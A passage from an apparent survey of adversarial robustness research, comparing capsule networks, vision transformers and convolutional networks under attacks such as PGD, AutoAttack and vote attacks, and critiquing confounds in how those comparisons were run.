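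| BIM | 0.15 | 24.43 | 8.12 | 2.9 | 50.25 | 31.46 |
| PGD | 0 | 17.3 | 4.83 | 0.06 | 34.82 | 8.11 |
| DeepFool | 0.08 | 26.55 | 20.83 | 3.05 | 45.76 | 39.31 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.24 | 18.91 | 6.66 | 2.16 | 44.29 | 27.94 |

Under ordinary PGD, the capsule network looks much more robust than ResNet-18. Most of that lead disappears when the attacker computes the loss on the votes, which lowers the capsule network's accuracy from 17.3% to 4.83% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.82% to 8.11% on SVHN. Capsule networks look far more robust under FGSM than under PGD, so the early claims based on FGSM deserve little weight. BIM also makes them look more robust, but it ran for 10 steps where PGD ran for 50, and Gu and colleagues note that it had not converged.

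They also found that on clean images, most votes for the correct class point in roughly the same direction as that class's output capsule. On perturbed images, most of these votes are nearly perpendicular to it and contribute little, while the votes for the strongest wrong class grow longer and receive more routing weight. Routing was designed to favour votes that agree with one another, so an attacker who can alter the underlying features can make the wrong votes agree and thereby increase their weight.

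The vote attack's success does not quite show that routing was responsible, because computing the loss on the average vote both removes the routing and moves the calculation off the flat part of the squashing function. The network has 1,024 primary capsules, so with dynamic routing's starting weights of 0.1, the sum that enters this function is about a hundred times as long as the average vote. A capsule at $r=10$ in the full network would therefore be near $r=0.1$ in the attack. One could separate the two effects by leaving the routing in and attacking $\ln r$, as Michels and colleagues did with their Carlini–Wagner attack.

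The attack's success depended heavily on how the loss was calculated. When Gu and colleagues squashed each vote before averaging, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed almost unchanged, at 4.06%. When they computed a separate loss for each vote and averaged the losses, it rose to 43.31%, because a few strong votes dominated the gradient. Testing with only this last version would have made an undefended network seem much more robust than it was.

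Transfer attacks support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, perturbations computed on ResNet-18 fooled capsule networks 97.53% of the time, about as often as they fooled ResNet-18 networks. Perturbations computed on capsule networks fooled capsule networks only 46.43% of the time with the ordinary attack and 55.34% with the vote attack. Gu and colleagues attribute the high transfer rate to the shared ResNet-18 layers, which is surely part of the explanation. But sharing layers doesn't explain why perturbations computed on ResNet-18 fool capsule networks more often than perturbations computed on capsule networks do. If the attacks used the same radius, the ResNet-18 perturbations left only about 2.5% of images correctly classified, compared with 4.83% for the vote attack, which reduces the capsule network's lead over ResNet-18 to almost nothing.

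Gu and colleagues declined to call capsule networks more robust, even though their figures still slightly favoured these networks. They noted that stronger attacks might lower the numbers further, and that the capsule network had more parameters because of its vote matrices. Going by the dimensions they give, these matrices add about 1.3 million weights to the roughly 11 million in a standard ResNet-18. The difference is modest, but it means the comparison changes capacity as well as architecture. Other studies have the same confound to different degrees. Hahn and colleagues' network with one layer of dynamic routing had 5.8 million parameters, against 0.3 million for plain ResNet-20, while in Hinton and colleagues' experiment the convolutional network was larger.

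Without a defense, both networks have close to zero accuracy under a good attack, so adversarial training gives a more informative comparison. Gu and colleagues trained each network on perturbations from 8-step PGD and tested it against 40-step PGD.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Ordinary attack | Vote attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 79.45% | 43.91% | – |
| CIFAR-10, capsules | 75.0% | 45.49% | 43.65% |
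| CIFAR-10, capsules also trained on vote attacks | 76.42% | 49.62% | 44.12% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 87.9% | 36.05% | – |
| SVHN, capsules | 86.0% | 33.40% | 30.44% |
| SVHN, capsules also trained on vote attacks | 83.89% | 39.13% | 34.92% |

On CIFAR-10, the two architectures have nearly equal robust accuracy (43.91% and 43.65%), but the capsule network's clean accuracy is more than four points lower. On SVHN, the capsule network is lower on both measures. Adding vote attacks to the training makes it more robust to both kinds of attack, though on SVHN it still trails ResNet-18 and loses more clean accuracy. If tested only with the ordinary attack, capsule networks trained this way would appear to beat ResNet-18 by about six points on CIFAR-10 and three on SVHN.

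The capsules' supposed skill with changes of viewpoint did not help them under attack either. When Gu and colleagues shifted the CIFAR-10 test pictures by up to two pixels and rotated them by up to 15 degrees, both networks had a clean accuracy of about 86%. The ordinary PGD attack reduced the undefended capsule network's accuracy to 5.82%, compared with 17.3% on the unaltered pictures, and the vote attack reduced it to 1.15%. A separate study by Gu and colleagues, *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, examines the components of the capsule design one at a time on distorted and overlapping digits, without adversarial attacks.

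### Detection by reconstruction

Capsule networks also led to a defence that tries to detect perturbed pictures instead of classifying them correctly. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton proposed it in 2018, and Qin and colleagues developed it in 2020. At test time, the reconstruction network redraws the picture from the winning capsule's vector. If a perturbation has made a picture of a shirt activate the capsule for a shoe, the redrawn picture should look like a shoe and differ considerably from the input. The system rejects any picture whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, which Qin and colleagues set so that it would also reject 5% of clean pictures.

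The defence makes the attacker's job harder because the perturbation must both fool the classifier and keep the reconstruction close to the input. Qin and colleagues tested it against an attack designed to do both. Some of the perturbed images that escaped detection had come to look like the target class to people too, so the network's classification was arguably correct. Gu and colleagues later added their vote attack to this attack, and more perturbed images escaped detection.

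### Deeper and newer capsule networks

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats a checklist for sound robustness tests that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. The checklist calls for attacks adapted to the model, several kinds of attack, and a check that each attack has converged. Most work on newer capsule designs has not met these criteria.

Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023) concluded in *RobCaps* that capsule networks are more robust overall than a traditional convolutional network of similar size. They compared DeepCaps, a deeper capsule network, with ResNet-20 and with a plain convolutional network as deep as DeepCaps. All the networks had the same data augmentation and training settings, but the capsule networks used a different loss and the extra reconstruction term. The attacks were standard PGD and Carlini–Wagner, neither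 adapted to capsules. The paper doesn't state the number of PGD steps, and Carlini–Wagner was limited to 10 iterations on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10.

Under PGD, ResNet-20 was more robust than DeepCaps on MNIST but less robust on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, and on CIFAR-10. On MNIST at ε = 0.05, DeepCaps kept 1.20% accuracy and ResNet-20 kept 86.78%. On GTSRB at ε = 0.02, DeepCaps kept 50.35% and ResNet-20 kept 18.99%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.005, little more than one grey level, DeepCaps kept 37.49% and ResNet-20 kept 1.41%. The plain convolutional network also did worse than DeepCaps on GTSRB and CIFAR-10. Marchisio and colleagues attribute the reversal to the greater complexity of the images in those two datasets, which they think capsules handle better.

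Attacks give only an upper bound on robustness, so the low figures in that comparison are more trustworthy than the high ones. DeepCaps is certainly fragile on MNIST, as is ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. It is unknown whether DeepCaps would keep its 37.49% on CIFAR-10 under an attack on its votes, and Gu and colleagues' results give reason to doubt it.

The Carlini–Wagner attack, capped at five iterations, is even harder to interpret. On MNIST it fooled ResNet-20 every time and DeepCaps 86.8% of the time, which reverses the PGD ranking on the same dataset. On CIFAR-10 it fooled both every time, with an average perturbation of 0.34 for DeepCaps and 0.12 for ResNet-20. Michels and colleagues, in contrast, had found the capsule network weaker than the convolutional one against this kind of attack on CIFAR-10. The two studies used different networks, but Michels and colleagues also ran the attack more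 carefully. They undid the squashing and searched for the best value of the constant $c$, whereas a cap of five iterations leaves little room for any search. The larger perturbation for DeepCaps, which Marchisio and colleagues treat as a sign of robustness, may only mean that the attack had too few iterations to shrink it.

They also removed dynamic routing from DeepCaps, which bears on Gu and colleagues' conjecture that routing obscures the gradient. If it does, the network should be easier to attack without routing. The network did become easier to attack with PGD, slightly on MNIST and more visibly on CIFAR-10. But it became harder to fool with the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose success rate on MNIST fell from 86.8% to 74.0% and whose average perturbation on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.34 to 0.46. With self-routing in the last layer, the attack's success rate on MNIST was only 48.6%. Marchisio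 and colleagues conclude that dynamic routing contributes little to robustness. That seems fair, but the evidence is too mixed to confirm or refute Gu and colleagues' conjecture.

They also adversarially trained DeepCaps, at ε = 0.03. This raised the average Carlini–Wagner perturbation on CIFAR-10 from 0.34 to 0.84. They did not train a convolutional network the same way, so the experiment shows that adversarial training works on capsules but does not show which architecture gains more from it.

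*MSPCaps* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposed a capsule network that takes features at three scales and routes them in a single pass. The paper tested it on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and 10-step BIM, again without adapting either attack to capsules. The large version, with 10.9 million parameters, kept high accuracy as ε grew. The small version, with 344,300 parameters, fell below the original 2017 capsule network once ε passed 0.01. The 2017 network was the only other model tested, so the test does not compare capsules with convolutions. Even among capsule networks the comparison is uneven, because the large version starts from 92.88% clean accuracy and the 2017 network from 74.88%. The large version's steady accuracy might be real robustness, but Hinton and colleagues' network also held up well under FGSM and BIM, and in Gu and colleagues' tests those two attacks overstated the robustness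 of capsules by a wide margin. A vote attack would need some changes to fit the new routing. AutoAttack, which none of these capsule studies used, includes a gradient-free attack, which could not be misled by the effects of routing or squashing on gradients.

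## Attacks on released vision transformers and convolutional networks

Most of the capsule studies trained their own small networks, but vision transformers came with published checkpoints, files of trained weights that anyone can download. In 2021 several research groups began attacking these checkpoints alongside published checkpoints of convolutional networks. The claim that transformers are the more robust architecture comes from their papers. The networks had no defence against adversarial perturbations, and the researchers attacked them as released, with the size, training data and training recipe their developers had chosen.

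### The gap at a quarter of a grey level

Shao and colleagues tested the widest range of networks, more than twenty. They ran 40-step PGD and AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet test images at $L_\infty$ radii from 0.001 to 0.01. The accuracies below are percentages.

| Network | Type | Clean | PGD, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | Transformer | 77.6 | 55.4 | 48.1 | 6.0 |
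| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 | 5.4 |
| DeiT-B/16 | Transformer | 81.3 | 46.6 | 20.4 | 0.3 |
| Swin-S | Transformer | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | Neither | 73.8 | 41.9 | 34.5 | 3.8 |
| SEResNet50 | Convolutional | 75.7 | 35.4 | 21.6 | 0.6 |
| VGG16 | Convolutional | 71.6 | 26.3 | 16.7 | 0.5 |
| ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 82.7 | 42.4 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | Convolutional | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 0.2 |

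ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 are the small and base sizes of the original vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches, here 16 pixels on a side. DeiT-B/16 has the same architecture as ViT-B/16 but a different training recipe. ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional network with many design choices taken from transformers.

Under AutoAttack at 0.001, the two original transformers kept 48.1% and 39.8%, while the best convolutional network, SEResNet50, kept 21.6%. With 1,000 images the sampling error is below two points, so the difference between these checkpoints is real. Shao and colleagues' headline comparison is wider, with 59.8% for a ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimization and 16.7% for VGG16. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for parameters whose close neighbours also give a low loss. SEResNet50 does better than VGG16, but it has blocks that reweight whole feature maps,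 which Shao and colleagues count as a form of attention.

Self-attention alone doesn't explain the ranking. Swin uses self-attention, restricted to small windows that shift from layer to layer, and Swin-S scored below every convolutional network in the table. The larger Swin-B kept only 2.4%, less than any convolutional network that Shao and colleagues tested. They attribute this to the local windows, which is plausible, though Swin also cuts the image into much smaller squares than ViT-B/16 does. MLP-Mixer has no self-attention and instead mixes information between squares with small fully connected networks, yet its 34.5% is well above the convolutional results.

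Swin's results also show that PGD can understate differences in robustness. Swin was nine points behind ViT-B/16 under PGD and 32 points behind under AutoAttack. ConvNeXt-S and DeiT-B/16 each scored about 26 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while ViT-S/16 scored seven points lower. Shao and colleagues checked separately that PGD's loss on ViT-S/16 had levelled off, but the small drop under AutoAttack is better evidence that this network's PGD score is not just due to a weak attack.

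All these differences appear within a narrow range of radii, mostly below one grey level. At a radius of 0.003, ViT-S/16's accuracy was down to 6.0%, and at 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, no network kept more than 0.8% under AutoAttack. The gap also depends on what the attacker may change. When Shao and colleagues slightly warped the images instead of perturbing the pixel values, ViT-S/16 kept 12.4% accuracy and four convolutional networks between 10.8% and 11.8%.

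### Certified accuracy

Shao and colleagues also computed lower bounds on robustness, using denoised randomized smoothing. This method adds random Gaussian noise to a picture many times, removes the noise with a separate denoising network, and classifies each cleaned copy. The most frequent label is the answer. If that label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, the certified $L_2$ radius is

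$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, here 0.25, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, for example, $R$ is about 0.32. The certificate means that, with high probability, no perturbation smaller than $R$ can change the smoothed classifier's answer, whatever attack produces it.

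At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 44.8% for DeiT-S/16 and 39.7% for ViT-S/16, compared with 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S, 29.2% for SEResNet50, 26.8% for ResNet50 and 19.6% for VGG16. The original transformer design again did best, and a weak attack cannot explain the result because certified accuracy is not measured with an attack.

But the certificate covers the network together with its denoiser, and Shao and colleagues found the denoiser harder to train for ResNets. On noisy pictures without any attack, ViT-S/16 with its denoiser was right 64.8% of the time, while the ResNets were right 47.8% of the time. This 17-point gap is larger than the certified gap between ViT-S/16 and ResNet50 at any radius. Since $R$ depends only on how consistently the system labels noisy pictures, much of the transformer's certified advantage may come from better denoising.

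The certificates can be compared with the AutoAttack results because an $L_\infty$ perturbation of 0.001 on a 224 by 224 colour image has an $L_2$ norm of at most 0.39, so a certificate at radius 0.4 covers it. At that radius, certified accuracy was 44.2% for ViT-S/16 and 39.2% for ConvNeXt-S, a gap of five points, compared with 32 points under AutoAttack without smoothing. Smoothing evidently helps the convolutional network much more, so a ranking of smoothed classifiers is a poor guide to how far apart the original networks are.

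### From a tenth of a grey level to sixteen

Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, started from an even smaller radius than Shao and colleagues. They ran 20-step PGD on ImageNet-style pictures from a 2017 adversarial attack competition. The last five columns show the percentage of pictures each network got wrong, with the radius in grey levels. 21K marks networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million pictures, and 1K marks those trained only on ordinary ImageNet.

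| Network | Clean accuracy | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (21K) | 90.7 | 22.6 | 63.6 | 86.5 | 97.5 | 99.9 |
| ViT-L/16 (21K) | 89.3 | 22.8 | 60.1 | 80.9 | 95.8 | 100 |
| ViT-B/16 (1K) | 85.6 | 29.2 | 68.3 | 87.1 | 96.8 | 99.5 |
| ViT-L/16 (1K) | 79.2 | 44.9 | 77.0 | 90.6 | 97.1 | 99.2 |
| ResNet-18 (1K) | 83.7 | 46.1 | 90.0 | 97.8 | 99.9 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 (1K) | 93.0 | 35.8 | 86.3 | 97.9 | 99.5 | 100 |

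At 0.3 grey levels, every transformer did better than both ResNets. At 0.1, the order partly reverses: PGD's success rate was 44.9% against ViT-L/16 (1K) and 35.8% against ResNet-50. Benz and colleagues mention that transformers can be less robust at very small radii. However, their success rates include pictures that the network misclassifies without any attack, which make up 20.8% for this transformer and 7.0% for ResNet-50. Among the pictures each network had classified correctly, PGD fooled the transformer on about 30% and ResNet-50 on about 31%, so the reversal is almost entirely due to the difference in clean accuracy. With the same correction at 0.3 grey levels, the transformer still does better: PGD fooled it on 71% of pictures and ResNet-50 on 85%.

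Benz and colleagues also used attacks that need no gradients, and again found the transformers harder to fool. The boundary attack needed an average $L_2$ perturbation of 7.4 for ViT-L/16 and 1.7 for ResNet-50, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack needed only 0.46 and 0.37. The boundary attack's perturbations were therefore about sixteen times as large as necessary on the transformer and about five times as large as necessary on ResNet-50, so the fourfold gap between the two networks mostly reflects how slowly the attack converges on each.

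For perturbations of one grey level, the studies no longer agree. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) had the best-matched checkpoints of these studies. It tested transformers and ResNets of several sizes, with versions of both pre-trained on the same three collections, of 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. With the smallest collection, the transformers were more robust than ResNets of similar size, especially under PGD. With the middle one, ResNets did better under FGSM and transformers did better under PGD. The paper nevertheless concludes that the two families are "equally vulnerable" to PGD.

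Their PGD attack was rather weak. It took eight steps of an eighth of a grey level each, so a pixel value could reach the limit of one level only if all eight steps went in the same direction. A single step in the opposite direction left it at three quarters of a level. The disagreement between FGSM and PGD is another reason for caution. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suspect that FGSM is unusually effective against transformers because the first layer converts a whole square of the image at once, which spreads a single gradient step over a wide area.

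They also tried an attack that bears directly on the assumptions built into convolution, searching a grid of shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees for any combination that changed the model's answer. Transformers that split images into 16-pixel squares held up about as well as comparable ResNets, although their design does not make features shift with the image when it moves by a single pixel. Transformers that used 32-pixel squares did noticeably worse.

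Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) make the most confident claim in favour of transformers in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked seven transformers and three convolutional networks under several norms, using only pictures that all ten classified correctly. They concluded that "either vanilla ViTs or hybrid-ViTs are more robust than CNNs", where the hybrids are transformers with extra modules for local detail. This statement is weak because the most robust network changed from attack to attack, and a random ranking of the ten would put a transformer first 70% of the time.

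Some of Aldahdooh and colleagues' results favour convolutional networks. Under PGD with perturbations of up to one grey level, they found ResNets more robust than ViT-B/16 and two of the hybrids, and about as robust as ViT-L/16. Only the small ViT-S/16 was clearly more robust than the ResNets. At four grey levels, all ten networks had error rates between 98.4% and 100%. Two convolutional networks had the lowest rates, but only by a few images.

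Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, allowed perturbations of about sixteen grey levels on ImageNet and eight on CIFAR-10. Every network's accuracy fell to 0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and under the self-adjusting version of PGD that AutoAttack uses. The paper concludes that transformers are just as vulnerable as convolutional networks. This is right for perturbations that large, but the experiment can't detect the differences that Shao and colleagues measured at a radius about sixty times smaller. Testing with only the one-step attack FGSM would have made the largest convolutional network look more robust, since it kept 60.9% accuracy on ImageNet, about twice as much as any transformer. Under ordinary PGD, its accuracy fell to 0%.

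### Perturbations rarely carry over between families

Several of these groups also ran transfer attacks, testing perturbations made for one family on the other. Using perturbations of about sixteen grey levels, Benz and colleagues found that those made for convolutional networks fooled transformers 13.5% to 18.2% of the time, and those made for transformers fooled convolutional networks 20.5% to 40.9% of the time. Mahmood and colleagues got 7.6% to 26.6% in the first direction and 23.2% to 44.0% in the second. Bhojanapalli and colleagues used perturbations of one grey level and found that accuracy fell by at most 2.5 percentage points in either direction.

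A transformer's decision boundary may be just as close to the input as the source network's, but in a direction that the source network's gradient does not follow, so the asymmetry does not by itself show that transformers are more robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports that PGD perturbations computed on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 only 2.3% of the time, while PGD applied directly to ViT-B/16 fooled it every time at the same radius.

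Even for the same target model, the rate also depends on how the attacker computes the perturbation. Yu and colleagues raised the 2.3% rate to 13.4% by giving more weight to the gradient through ResNet-50's skip connections. For transfer in the other direction, randomly resizing and padding the image at each step raised the rate from 10.2% to 36.7%.

Perturbations can also transfer poorly between two convolutional networks or two vision transformers. Mahmood and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, perturbations from Big Transfer models, which are ResNets pre-trained on a large collection, fooled ordinary ResNets less than 10% of the time. On ImageNet, perturbations from a ViT-L/16 that takes 512-pixel images fooled a ViT-B/16 28.0% of the time, about as often as they fooled ResNet-50. Differences in training data and image size can apparently reduce transfer as much as differences in architecture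 do.

Mahmood and colleagues then tested whether a defender could exploit the low transfer. Their defence holds one transformer and one Big Transfer model and picks one at random for each picture. An attacker who targets only the transformer should succeed about 63% of the time on ImageNet: always when the transformer answers, and 26.3% of the time when the other network does. To beat this, they built an attack that adds up the gradients of both networks:

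$$x^{t+1} = x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(a_1 \nabla_x L_{\text{conv}} + a_2\, \varphi \odot \nabla_x L_{\text{trans}}\right).$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ weight the two networks, and φ is the transformer's attention map, multiplied in pixel by pixel. This attack succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet and 74.0% on CIFAR-10. So there is usually a single small perturbation that fools both networks, but ordinary transfer attacks don't find it. The defence did work against attackers without access to the parameters. It raised robust accuracy on ImageNet by 32.1 points against one such attack, which could query the system 10,000 times per picture.

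### What else differs between the checkpoints

Most of these comparisons are between released checkpoints that differ in size, training images and training recipe as well as architecture. In Shao and colleagues' main comparison, the original transformers have 49 to 304 million parameters and the ResNet-50 variants have 25 to 28 million. The direction of the size effect is also unclear. ViT-S/16 was more robust than the larger ViT-B/16, but Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that larger networks tended to be more robust.

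The models differ just as much in pre-training. The original transformers were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, and most of the convolutional networks were trained only on ImageNet. Shao and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by testing two convolutional networks pre-trained on 100 million and 940 million pictures. Under AutoAttack at radius 0.001, these kept only 6.5% and 8.1% accuracy, less than a plain ResNet18, so they concluded that pre-training does not help. The control is imperfect because those networks were pre-trained on web pictures by other methods, not on ImageNet-21K. Bhojanapalli and colleagues, using better-matched checkpoints, concluded that pre-training does help. Benz and colleagues also found that a ViT-L/16 with extra pre-training did far better at small radii than one without it.

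The effect of the recipe is easiest to see in four of Shao and colleagues' checkpoints that share the ViT-B/16 architecture, except that one has an extra token. Their robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 0.001 were:

- 20.4% for DeiT-B/16, trained on ordinary ImageNet with strong augmentation;
- 39.8% for the original ViT-B/16, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K;
- 42.7% for a DeiT-B/16 that also learned from a convolutional network's answers, through the extra token;
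- 59.8% for the version trained with sharpness-aware minimization, without large-scale pre-training or strong augmentation.

The spread is 39 points with the architecture practically fixed. The gap between the original ViT-B/16 and ResNet50-32x4d, which the claim about transformers is meant to explain, is 27 points. DeiT-B/16 even falls slightly below SEResNet50. Training recipes can clearly produce a gap as large as the one between the families, although this doesn't prove that they caused it.

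Papers that name the same checkpoint do not always test the same setup. The four papers that report clean ImageNet accuracy for ViT-B/16 give 75.7%, 80.3%, 81.4% and 81.8%, so either the weights or the image preprocessing must have differed.

Benz and colleagues acknowledge that with public checkpoints it is "nearly impossible to rule out all other factors". In a 2026 review, *In Transformer We Trust?*, Mondal and Jagtap write that the early claims often rested on "unfair comparisons" between large, heavily pre-trained transformers and smaller convolutional networks, and that transformers remain as vulnerable to adversarial attacks. This criticism applies to Shao and colleagues' main comparison, but much less to the work of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who matched the pre-training datasets. Mondal and Jagtap also wrongly attribute the 59.8% result to adversarial training, although that network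 never saw an adversarial perturbation in training. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the comparisons between the two families as largely empirical, with no analysis of how the networks learn or of what attention contributes during adversarial training.

The obvious remedy is to train both architectures the same way. Shao and colleagues instead chose networks tuned separately by their own designers, arguing that a shared recipe can favour one family. This concern is fair, since a recipe developed over years for ResNets may train a transformer badly, and the comparison would then measure the poor fit. But the designers tuned these networks mainly for accuracy on clean pictures, and the four versions of ViT-B/16 show how much robustness can vary when nobody tunes for it. Comparing separately tuned networks is fair for someone choosing which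 checkpoint to download, but finding out whether self-attention or convolution makes the difference requires training both with the same recipe. Preferably, the comparison should be repeated with other recipes to see whether the result depends on the choice.

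## Experiments that give both architectures the same training

Several research groups have compared convolutional networks and transformers after matching their size, training images and, as far as possible, training recipe. The recipe is the hardest part to match, because settings that work well for one architecture can work very badly for another. Wu, Song and colleagues reported an extreme example in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). When they adversarially trained a transformer on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimizer for convolutional networks, it classified only 75.06% of clean images correctly. With Lion, a newer optimizer, the same transformer classified 94.35% correctly. Most published comparisons therefore use only part of the same recipe for both architectures and choose the other settings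 to suit each network.

### ResNet-50 and DeiT-S

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters) with DeiT-S, a small transformer (about 22 million). They trained both only on ImageNet, for 100 epochs (passes through the data). For ResNet-50 they used SGD, a learning rate that dropped in steps, and no regularization except weight decay. For DeiT-S they used AdamW, which adapts its step size to each parameter, a smoothly falling learning rate, and three strong kinds of augmentation: RandAug, which distorts pictures at random; Mixup, which blends two pictures; and CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another.

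So the two recipes were not identical, but the networks matched in size, data, training length and clean accuracy (76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S).

Under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At 4/255, both fell to 0%. The 4.3-point gap at the smaller radius is too large to be sampling error with 50,000 test images, but the optimizer or augmentation could still explain it. It is also far smaller than the 27-point gap that Shao and colleagues found between the released ViT-B/16 and ResNet50-32x4d. Bai and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 with DeiT-S's optimizer, schedule and augmentation, and it reached 76.3% clean accuracy. Attacking that network would have been the most direct test, but they used it only to study distribution shift, where test images differ in kind from training images.

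Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object that Bai and colleagues held the transformer back by shortening its training and removing some of its usual regularization. Bai and colleagues' own figures support this objection. With the full 300-epoch recipe, DeiT-S rose to 79.9% clean accuracy and ResNet-50 only to 78.1%, so the short recipe had lowered the transformer's accuracy more. Pinto and colleagues' experiments, like those in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022), measure robustness to distribution shift, not to adversarial attacks.

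### Adversarial training and the GELU result

Attacks with a radius of 4/255 defeat both undefended networks completely, so Bai and colleagues adversarially trained them at that radius, using a single PGD step to generate each perturbation. The standard settings worked for ResNet-50 but not for DeiT-S, which ended with about 4% accuracy against a five-step attack. They concluded that strong augmentation and adversarial perturbations together made the training images too hard. When they gradually strengthened the augmentation over the first ten epochs, DeiT-S reached about 44%.

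Swapping the training recipes hurt both models. With SGD, step decay and no strong augmentation, DeiT-S trained stably but lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points of accuracy against 100-step PGD. ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW, and with the transformer's augmentation it became unstable and sometimes collapsed.

ResNet-50 did benefit from using the transformer's activation function, the nonlinear function that a network applies to each neuron's output. Convolutional networks usually use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, while transformers usually use a smooth function called GELU. The table gives accuracy in percent after adversarial training, with all attacks at 4/255.

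| Network | Activation | Clean | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 38.70 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 44.01 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 43.95 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

Under AutoAttack, ResNet-50 with ReLU is nine points less accurate than DeiT-S, but replacing ReLU with GELU closes the gap. Under the weak five-step attack, GELU improves ResNet-50's accuracy by only about five points. Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the improvement, because it is larger under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack.

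The near-perfect tie is partly luck, since the sampling error is about 0.2 points. It also depends on training each network with its own optimizer and augmentation. If both networks use GELU and the convolutional recipe, ResNet-50 leads by 40.27% to 31.9% under 100-step PGD. With the transformer's recipe, ResNet-50 may not train at all. Identical training can therefore favour either architecture, depending on which recipe the experimenter picks.

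Some of these collapses may only reflect poor settings. When Wu and colleagues trained a convolutional network with the transformer's Lion settings, its training was unstable too, until they halved the learning rate and doubled the weight decay. The network then reached 67.42% robust accuracy, about the same as the 67.31% it reached with SGD.

### Why a smooth activation helps

The slope of ReLU is 0 for any negative input and 1 for any positive one. GELU multiplies its input by the normal distribution function Φ, so its slope changes gradually:

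$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}'(x) = \Phi(x) + x\,\phi(x),$$

where φ is the normal density. Between $x=-0.1$ and $x=0.1$, the slope of GELU rises from about 0.42 to 0.58, while that of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1.

Adversarial training uses gradients both to find the perturbation and to update the parameters. A ReLU neuron whose input is −0.1 contributes nothing to the gradient, so a one-step attack doesn't account for it, even if the perturbation would raise its input to 0.1 and activate it. With GELU, the gradient at the starting point predicts the effect of the step much better, so the attack finds more damaging perturbations for the network to learn from. The parameter updates also change less abruptly when the image changes slightly. Bai and colleagues likewise blame ReLU's lack of smoothness, following earlier work on adversarial training, although they did not measure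 these two effects separately.

They describe GELU as part of the transformer's "training recipe". But an activation function remains part of the network after training, so it is more natural to call it architecture. On that view, their experiment shows that an architectural change can shift robust accuracy by nine points without replacing convolution with self-attention. Unlike locality or weight sharing, a smooth activation expresses no assumption about images. They did not train DeiT-S with ReLU, so it is unclear whether the transformer depends on GELU as much as ResNet-50 does. They reached a similar conclusion about attacks with texture patches, where the difference came from augmentation.

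### Aligned training without adversarial examples

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, came to the opposite conclusion. They trained 49 architectures on ImageNet for 100 epochs with the same basic augmentation, learning-rate schedule and label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of the correct label. But they used SGD for the convolutional networks and AdamW for the transformers and MLP-Mixers, whose training would have failed with SGD. Under AutoAttack, the five most robust networks were all transformers.

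This recipe put the transformers at a disadvantage, as Pinto and colleagues would expect. ViT-B/16 had a clean accuracy of only 66.6%, compared with 76.3% for ResNet-50. Tang and colleagues measured robustness as the share of correctly classified pictures that stay correctly classified under attack. This measure can overstate the robustness of a weak network, because the pictures it gets right are probably the easy ones.

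The transformers still lead after correcting for this. At the smallest radii, including half a grey level for $L_\infty$ attacks, 22.3% of the pictures that ViT-B/16 classified correctly survived every attack, or 14.8% of all pictures. For WideResNet-101-2, a large convolutional network, 9.6% of the correctly classified pictures survived, so the share of all pictures must be below 9.6%. Tang and colleagues also trained ViT-B/16 with the full DeiT recipe, which raised its clean accuracy to 75.1% but hardly changed the share of all pictures that survived, at 14.0%.

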